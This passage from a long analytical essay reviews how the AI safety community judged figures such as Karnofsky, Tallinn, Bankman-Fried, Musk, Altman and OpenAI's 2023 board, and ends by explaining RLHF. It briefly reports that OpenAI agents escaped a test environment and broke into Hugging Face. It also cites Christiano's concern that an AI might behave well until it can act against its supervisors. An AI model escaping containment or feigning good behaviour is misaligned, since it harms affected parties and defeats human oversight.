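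Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the foundation had not made the grant to speed OpenAI up. He accepted that an obviously bad grant would count against everyone behind it, but said the critic had to show that this one was obviously bad in 2017, and he thought the arguments fell far short of showing that. He also noted that when the board dismissed Altman, betting markets gave a substantial chance that Altman would stay out. If Altman had, Shlegeris argued, few people who wanted him gone would have called the foundation's influence disappointing.

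That is a good answer to a critic who relies on how the board fight ended, but a weaker one to someone who had predicted the failure. Another participant said he had argued publicly since 2018 that the labs' incentives would defeat attempts to gain influence inside them, and that the conflicts of interest would do damage. This suggests that a careful observer could have seen the problem before ChatGPT, but 2018 was a year after Karnofsky made the grant, so it doesn't settle what he should have known at the time.

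Some critics think it was defensible to buy the board seat but a mistake to lose it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, took his place, but the foundation had no lasting right to a seat. One commenter who contacted the foundation learned that the formal arrangement had lapsed after three years. Critics also complain that when someone asked Karnofsky in 2022 about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, he said he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. They think he could have found out. These complaints concern what he did after the 2017 grant, so someone could accept all of them and still approve of the grant.

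The personal ties look more important now than they did in 2017. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* lists Karnofsky with both Amodeis among the people who sold Anthropic shares in April 2026. This gives people who distrusted the circle more reason to ask whose interests its judgments served, though it doesn't show that the 2017 decision was corrupt.

### Whether OpenAI needed the money

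Karnofsky has defended the grant without claiming certainty. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had also set good precedents and was more interested in the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He would not call the grant one of the foundation's worse ones.

Dustin Moskovitz goes further, putting the probability that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant at "effectively 0%". After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round before 2019 and created its for-profit arm sooner, and that its other early backers might have given more. He says Altman was inviting the foundation to join in and showed no sign of needing the money to avoid a worse deal elsewhere. Moskovitz hopes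 the grant slowed acceleration and is sceptical that it added any.

His opponents mostly accept that OpenAI would have existed anyway. Their worry is that $30 million let it run more experiments, or spared it from taking money on worse terms. One of them compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing an impressive model. The effect of the grant then depends on how much other money OpenAI had:

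- With nothing else, 30 draws give a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, which is 1 − 0.99³⁰.
- With $100 million already available, the grant raises the chance from 63 to 73 per cent.
- With $1 billion available, success is almost certain anyway and the grant adds practically nothing.

OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, and Moskovitz notes that in theory it could have drawn on them. But in 2017 the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that the backers were not obliged to pay. Gwern guessed that OpenAI cost about $9 million a year to run, which would have made the grant worth more than three years of its costs. That guess was probably too low, because OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. The foundation's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that total.

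Moskovitz thinks the urn is a bad analogy. He sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that was purely a research lab for most of its life, and saw investors fund it because they liked the story and the smaller milestones along the way. OpenAI had well-known founders and could probably have raised money the same way, so it would very likely have existed without the grant. It is plausible, but much less certain, that the grant did nothing to speed OpenAI up. The main source for that claim is Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant.

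The benefits are even harder to check. Moskovitz says Karnofsky kept room on the board for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but was unsure how much he could legally disclose. A forum user remembered Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the foundation, saying that the seat had led to good changes she could not describe. If Karnofsky did achieve something on the board, confidentiality has kept him from getting credit for it.

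### Jaan Tallinn's second thoughts

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype and learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky. They met in March 2009 and talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Tallinn became one of the movement's largest donors. He also invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board.

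In 2011 Tallinn discussed the danger of AI by phone with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei. *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, the Estonian public broadcaster ERR's summary of a Wall Street Journal profile, describes the transcript. Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in double digits and compared his work to defusing a bomb. Amodei was not sure there was a bomb, and wondered whether people's efforts to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off.

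Ten years later, when Amodei started Anthropic, Tallinn led its first large funding round, worth $124 million. He told Semafor he had thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but had also thought "this is proliferation", because another lab would add to the competition. Rather than take a board seat himself, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a former head of MIRI whom he trusted to represent his worries.

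Tallinn's general reason for buying shares in AI companies was to "displace money that doesn't care". He reasoned that if he stayed out, a less scrupulous investor would take his place. This argument holds only if other investors are ready to buy the same shares, because otherwise his money adds to the total invested, and if an investor who cares can change what the company does.

The first condition probably did not hold well when Tallinn invested. Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's first funding was very hard to find, and Anthropic had no product in 2021. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites a CNBC report that Tallinn did not expect to make a profit from it. Money from careless investors was much easier to find by 2023, when investors were competing to get into AI start-ups, but by then Tallinn had already helped Anthropic when it was most likely to need him.

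The second condition seems to have failed as well. According to ERR's summary, Sebastian Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, says the company's founders did not want to listen to Tallinn and did not. Tallinn said in 2026 that a single shareholder's voice at Anthropic had weakened as the company grew.

Jaan Tallinn said of the strategy in April 2023 that "Plan A failed." He was speaking to Semafor shortly after Anthropic and other labs he had funded declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more careful than any other lab he had seen, but he was not sure that it or anyone else should be building such systems. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies could use to train new ones.

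Tallinn had worried about proliferation from the start, so his change of mind was partly about how much weight to give that worry. He had also learned that careful companies would not necessarily support a slowdown in public. He has said that his strategy disappointed him while still holding the shares, which few people do, and this makes his account more credible than a defence would have been. It also makes him hard to classify, because he has criticised himself more sharply than anyone else on record has in this matter, and there is little sign that the safety community has turned against him.

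The press has mostly treated Jaan Tallinn as a paradox. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* ("For years he has warned that AI will destroy humanity") reports that he put about $60 million into Anthropic and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the flotation price of $83 a share, some 260 times what he invested. His friends say he plans to direct his proceeds from AI companies to safety charities. ERR puts his recorded gifts to AI safety at about $170 million, roughly 1 per cent of that stake. He could not yet have given away the rest in cash, because early shareholders may not sell for some months after the flotation. What he does once he can sell will probably affect his reputation more than anything he said in 2023.

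### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX's shares

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the best-known effective altruists. His charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, paid for AI safety work among other causes, and his companies put about $500 million into Anthropic. HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* dates the investment to late 2021, while Semafor's *FTX’s big AI bet could help bail out customers* dates it to the spring of 2022.

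In November 2022 a run on deposits exposed an $8 billion gap in FTX's customer accounts, and the fund disappeared with the exchange. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Moskovitz later wrote that his own foundation was spending too little on existential risk, partly because the FTX money had gone and partly because he now expected powerful AI sooner. He also thought the movement should press any future major donor with mysterious finances to submit to an audit. Neither lesson concerned whether funding Anthropic had been a good decision.

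The people winding up FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to repay creditors. iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas* reports that FTX held 44.54 million shares, and that 29.47 million sold for $884.1 million and about 15 million for $452 million, a total of $1.336 billion, or $30 a share. Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, so the same holding would have been 445.4 million shares when trading began that November.

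| Price per share, after the split | Value of 445.4 million shares | Multiple of the 2024 proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (average sale price in 2024) | $1.34 billion | 1 |
| $83.00 (flotation price) | $37.0 billion | 28 |
| $97.17 (first day's close) | $43.3 billion | 32 |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $49.7 billion | 37 |

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives figures that add up to 18.09 billion Anthropic shares after the flotation, including employees' options and shares set aside for future awards. FTX's 445.4 million shares would have been 2.46 per cent of that total, again worth about $43 billion at Anthropic's closing value of $1.76 trillion. Using the 13.56 per cent that FTX first bought, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), would give about $238 billion. That overstates the stake because Anthropic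 kept issuing shares to new investors and staff, which had reduced FTX's holding to 7.8 per cent by 2024 even though it had sold nothing.

The $43 billion figure already accounts for later dilution, despite Minfin's warning that it doesn't, because it is calculated from the number of shares. Minfin is right that the estate might have faced tax and limits on selling, and that so large a sale would have pushed the price down.

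FTX's liquidators had a reasonable case for selling its Anthropic shares in 2024, though they have since had some criticism for selling too early. They raised $1.34 billion from shares that FTX had bought for $500 million. The money was for people waiting to be repaid, so the liquidators could not gamble as an ordinary investor might. Under the plan that a court approved in October 2024, most customers were due at least 118 per cent of what their accounts had been worth in dollars when FTX failed. Semafor reported in June 2023 that the estate's bankers had considered keeping some of the shares in case AI companies became more valuable.

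Bankman-Fried instead uses the same numbers to argue that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone, and he cited the Anthropic investment in an appeal to the US Supreme Court in September 2026. According to HeadTopics, Judge Lewis Kaplan had already answered this argument by comparing him to a thief who takes the loot to Las Vegas and wins. The investment's success does not change the fact that customers had not agreed to it.

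### Two investors in one funding round

Bankman-Fried's company led Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022, and Tallinn also invested, as CzechCrunch notes. If all of FTX's $500 million went into that round, it supplied about 86 per cent of the money. Bankman-Fried should therefore get more credit for the round than Tallinn if Anthropic has made AI safer, and more blame if it has made the race worse. Coverage around the flotation, such as the New York Times' *How Sam Bankman-Fried Lost Out on a $35 Billion Jackpot From Anthropic* (2026), was mostly about the fortune he had lost.

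As part of his fraud, Bankman-Fried used customers' money to buy stakes in start-ups such as Anthropic. That made the purchase wrong whatever Anthropic did next. He wronged his customers just as much when he spent their money on luxury property. His disgrace is therefore a poor reason to think worse of Anthropic's other early backers, or of the idea that a safety-minded investor should fund a lab.

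Karnofsky's case is different because the outcome of his own decision hurt his reputation. He had paid for influence over OpenAI, and his critics can point to how little of it was left by the end of 2023. They may still be judging him too much by that outcome.

The rise in Anthropic's share price does not settle whether Tallinn chose well. According to ERR's summary, Rauno Miljand, who runs Tallinn's investment firm with him, says they would have reason to celebrate even if Anthropic failed and became worthless, because that would probably mean nobody had reached superintelligence yet and humanity had gained a few more years.

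## OpenAI's founders and the directors who dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI had critics long before Karnofsky joined its board. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit lab that would develop AI for the benefit of everyone. Google had bought DeepMind the year before and was well ahead of its rivals. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the founders thought people could best trust a non-profit to build AGI and keep it safe.

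Some of the founders had already written about their fear of AI. In February 2015 Altman said on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

These fears made OpenAI appealing to people who shared them, and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was the most substantial endorsement on safety grounds. But support was never universal. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who moved in AI-risk circles in 2015 thinks the founders sincerely meant to create a charity, but recalls that "the most careful thinkers were against it". This is one person's memory from years later, though the objections themselves are easier to date.

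### Objections from 2015 to 2017

When OpenAI launched, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that it would make its work available to everyone. Levy asked whether that would help a Dr Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, so if many people had AIs, they would restrain the occasional bad actor. He thought this was much safer than having a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

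Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many readers in the safety community, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong threat. He imagined a Dr Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and a Dr Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. Dr Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. Dr Good can win only if he starts with a lead, perhaps because the best researchers join him, and publishing everything would erase that lead. Making AI open would therefore let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

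Alexander explicitly assumed that AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month, which he called a "hard takeoff", and that such an AI would be hard to control. He granted that if AI improved slowly and obeyed its users, spreading it widely would be a sensible way to stop anyone from gaining too much power. He also considered the dangers OpenAI might be trying to prevent, such as monopoly and inequality, and thought none bad enough to justify a higher risk of extinction.

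Others objected to a second lab regardless of what it published. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), the blogger Benjamin Hoffman argued that OpenAI had become a credible competitor to DeepMind, and that the race between them made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone.

The founders knew about Alexander's objection almost at once. In January 2016 somebody sent his essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. In a reply partly reproduced in Willison (2024), Sutskever conceded that in a hard takeoff, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to succeeding, though sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk's first lawsuit.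 It shows that OpenAI's later secrecy was consistent with what its leaders had planned in private, and that this plan differed from what Altman had told Levy a few weeks before the exchange.

The complaint that OpenAI's founders started a race therefore doesn't depend on hindsight. Alexander's warning about openness has held up less well. OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for months in 2019 and sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model itself, and AI has improved over years rather than in the sudden jump he described. The complaint that OpenAI abandoned charity for profit was much harder to anticipate in 2015, when, as the Astral Codex Ten commenter remembers, it seemed "kind of crazy" to expect AI to make money. None of these early critics questioned Altman's honesty, though dishonesty later became the main charge against him.

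### Musk as donor, rival and plaintiff

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in February 2018 after a struggle over who would run it.

Emails made public through Musk's lawsuits show how much the founders distrusted one another by September 2017, when they were discussing a for-profit company that could raise more money. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms would give him a path to absolute control over AGI, and reminded him that they had started OpenAI to avoid an AI dictatorship. In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a non-profit. In private notes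 from late 2017, Brockman wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the non-profit and then converted it three months later, they would have lied.

The emails are good evidence that the founders' fear of AI was more than publicity, since Altman and Musk discussed it in private before OpenAI existed. They are also good evidence that the founders were ambitious from early on and saw that ambition in each other.

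Musk's position then changed considerably. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month halt and registered a new AI company, xAI. A news report from shortly before, reproduced in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, described him recruiting researchers to develop an alternative to ChatGPT. He had been complaining that OpenAI's safeguards made its models "woke". When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety documentation, safety researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it.

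Someone who admired Musk's donations and dislikes xAI has not necessarily reversed a judgment, because these are different acts. Opinions of OpenAI's founding are a better test because they concern a single act. In 2023, Alexander blamed Musk for the founding, writing that an AI race was the one thing everyone had been trying to avoid in the early 2010s, but he had also objected to it in 2015. The clearest reversal about OpenAI's founders is by Musk himself, who funded them and later sued them.

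Musk first sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning his donation into an $800 billion business that had abandoned its mission. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, Daily Journal reports. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his money and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). They also called the suit a tactic for slowing a rival, which Musk denied (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). His former co-founders said he had known about their plans all along, according to PBS.

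On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found the claims were too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promise to be a charity. Musk wrote afterwards that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when, but the verdict doesn't settle whether they did.

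The jury's finding implies that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue earlier than he did. That weakens the explanation that he turned hostile because of facts that came out late.

The case was still open in the autumn of 2026. Musk had announced an appeal but had not yet filed one, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* ("The AI lawsuit of the century is to be continued"). The court had not granted his request for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, which would have let him appeal at once. The remaining claims mostly concern competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors, for instance by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing them. The judge has doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce. OpenAI has countersued, and since July a mediator has been trying to settle the whole dispute. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade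 Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets. Unless an appeal succeeds, no court is likely to decide whether the founders kept their word.

### How Altman lost the safety community's trust

Altman kept the safety community's goodwill for longer. In 2017 he explained OpenAI's non-profit status by saying, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole," according to an open letter from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring. In 2023 he signed the statement on extinction. He also published an essay on superintelligence with Brockman and Sutskever. According to The Decoder's summary, the essay called for the public to decide democratically what limits to place on such systems.

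Some people seemed to think well of Altman only because they didn't criticise him publicly. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, writes in *What just happened?* that people gave Altman the benefit of the doubt for years while he pursued "enormously power-seeking strategies". Ngo blames fear of criticising powerful people and a habit of interpreting them charitably. He recently reread an old post that criticised the AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was scared that it would alienate OpenAI, and he is now horrified by how sycophantic he was. If others felt the same fear, more people already had doubts than the mild public comments of those years suggest.

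Open criticism became common in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had jointly led its team on controlling superintelligent AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces the reply from Altman and Brockman, who wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that practical experience could help guide them.

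The non-disparagement agreements became public the same week and did more damage to Altman personally. OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and had Altman's signature on them. He may have signed them without reading closely. But in a 2025 court filing, Todor Markov, a former employee who by then worked for Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew.

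In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its non-profit a minority shareholder with no control over the business, which confirmed many people's suspicions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made it accept 20 conditions instead. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer explains that the non-profit kept control over safety and security decisions and a 26 per cent stake then worth about $130 billion. The non-profit also lost its exclusive claim on AGI, which Microsoft may now sell independently until 2032. Whitmer thought this far better than the original proposal but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". Altman's 2017 answer that OpenAI was accountable only to humanity is no longer true, because the company now has to consider shareholders on everything except safety and security.

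### The proposal for limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies keep humanity in charge by agreeing to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman had already backed Dario Amodei's call in September to "pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He conceded that the new proposal was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Less than four years earlier, he had thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon.

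The proposed measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be an assistant. If a text has N word-pieces and the model gives the correct piece at place i a probability pᵢ, the model's loss is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct piece a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

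OpenAI had published its own scores the week before, and people who distrust the company praised it for doing so. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for sharing the data even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage. He quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had shared "More than Anthropic did!" Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures.

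The proposal itself got a cooler reception:

- Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to do things like write code. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable that way.
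- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.
- Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, an education technologist's short commentary, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.
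- Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called an OpenAI post on keeping people in charge "excellent", but complained that a promise not to hand the future to AI "is not a plan".

OpenAI's record on its own thresholds gave the sceptics some support. In a September audit, Not For Private Gain (2026) examined OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to update these rules before any model reached a critical level of ability, but had not done so when it judged that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that they did not need to stop it. Axios reports that Alex Bores, the New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat laws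 in several states that would require outside audits.

In September, however, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models at what Altman and Brockman called "a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because supporting a limit without a number requires no sacrifice. Altman has won credit for particular acts in late 2026, but many of the people who gave it still don't trust him on other matters.

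### The directors' decision in November 2023

Four of OpenAI's six directors had reached a similar conclusion about Altman three years earlier. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors who also worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the mission rather than to investors.

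On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Their announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no examples.

The initial reaction to the directors was harsh. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it himself and wrote that he deeply regretted his part. Gwern's index of that week's coverage includes a headline about investors considering a lawsuit against the board. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

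Many people assumed, probably wrongly, that the directors had dismissed Altman to slow AI down. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, and one headline in Gwern's index presents Altman's return as showing the limits of the belief that AI must slow down. The assumption hurt the movement as well as the directors. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend, said he had checked its reasoning before taking the job and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

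### Evidence about their reasons

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said Altman had made the board's job difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases lying. She said the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, she said, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

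Later reporting added verifiable details. *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in late 2022 at which Altman said an internal safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the board had approved only one. On another occasion, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model did not need a safety review. Murati asked the top lawyer, who denied it.

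Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo. He began the memo by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and he had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

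This evidence strongly supports the directors' claim that they had lost trust in Altman for substantive reasons. Two of his most senior colleagues had complained about him independently of the outside directors, and their complaints resembled what those directors had seen themselves. The evidence gives less support to the idea that the directors stopped a specific danger. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, reported in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

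The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because a director who gets false information about safety reviews cannot tell whether a product is safe. Honesty therefore mattered to the mission even if no one was worried about a particular product.

### Evidence about how they did it

The disclosures mostly suggest that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted hastily, without warning important outside parties, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also described talks about merging with Anthropic in the days after the dismissal, which suggests that the directors had settled little in advance.

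Toner said secrecy was necessary because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board once he had any inkling of the plan. His quick return makes this believable, but her argument explains only why the directors kept quiet before the dismissal. Afterwards, employees, investors and reporters wanted an example of what Altman had done, and the directors gave none in public. According to Hagey, they felt unable to reveal that much of their evidence came from Murati, who was by then running the company and soon joined the calls for Altman's return.

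The directors could have foreseen some of the resistance. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. The employees' letter is therefore weak evidence that Altman had been honest, because many signers stood to lose a lot of money if he stayed away, and most had never seen the memo.

### Whether later events vindicated them

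The directors' supporters point out that people with no connection to the board later accused Altman of similar things. The exit agreements are the closest parallel, since he denied knowing about a power he had approved with his signature. Toner and McCauley concluded in a May 2024 article for *The Economist* that companies like OpenAI cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Supporters see the 2024 plan to sideline the non-profit as proof.

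OpenAI's next board rejected this. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, and the economist Larry Summers replied in the same magazine that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They added that ChatGPT's release had seemed minor because the model it ran on had already been available for more than eight months. This fairly answers one of Toner's examples, but it doesn't address her complaints about safety approvals and the start-up fund. Other critics think the directors who dismissed Altman set back their own cause, because they used the board's greatest power, failed, and left him stronger.

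Some of the evidence that vindicates the directors is weaker than it looks because dismissing Altman helped to produce it. Leike and Sutskever left a company whose safety-minded directors had just lost, and they might have stayed if the board had never acted. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that OpenAI needed strong oversight in 2026, but it has no bearing on whether Altman told his directors the truth in 2023. The stronger evidence predates 17 November: the false claim about safety approvals, the memo, and the exit papers that OpenAI was already using.

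On that evidence, the directors had good reason to stop trusting Altman and a reasonable though not conclusive case for dismissing him. They also handled the dismissal badly by any standard available to them at the time. Nobody has surveyed the safety community, but its public comments since 2024 have been much more favorable to the directors' reasons than the first week's coverage. Opinion of their methods has hardly improved. In this case, the reversal came mostly because people learned more about what the directors already knew.

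The four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman now have very different reputations. Toner became a prominent critic of self-regulation, and McCauley has mostly stayed out of public view. Sutskever, who changed sides within three days, founded the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

D'Angelo kept his board seat and now belongs to the non-profit's four-member committee, which can block OpenAI's models on safety grounds. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone on the non-profit's staff helps them with the work.

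## Paul Christiano and learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, more than five years after leaving the company. He had led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. One veteran of the field remembers him and Yudkowsky as the field's two main thinkers in those years. Yudkowsky was the pessimist, while Christiano thought people had a reasonable chance of aligning AI built by ordinary methods.

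His best-known work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used it to turn language models into assistants. Many alignment researchers saw it as practical progress, but some of them now treat it as the clearest example of safety work that sped up AI.

### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This makes it fluent but doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. RLHF turns those choices into a score, and the model is trained to raise it.

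Christiano and his co-authors, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, introduced the method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They calculated that 5,000 human judgments took about five hours, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. The cost mattered because most researchers Christiano talked to had assumed that human judgment was too expensive to train on.

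Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is *supervised* training.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers as the contractors would.
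3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). It predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring option an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

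In the third step the language model tries to maximise the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π₀ is the answer's probability under the model from the first step, π is its probability under the model being trained, and β scales the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates and people would dislike.

The finished model therefore follows the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

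### A first step towards supervising stronger systems

Christiano never thought RLHF would be enough. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. He expected the basic version to have problems as systems became more capable, because people cannot judge the consequences of actions they don't understand. An AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to act against its supervisors, and then do so too quickly for anyone to respond.

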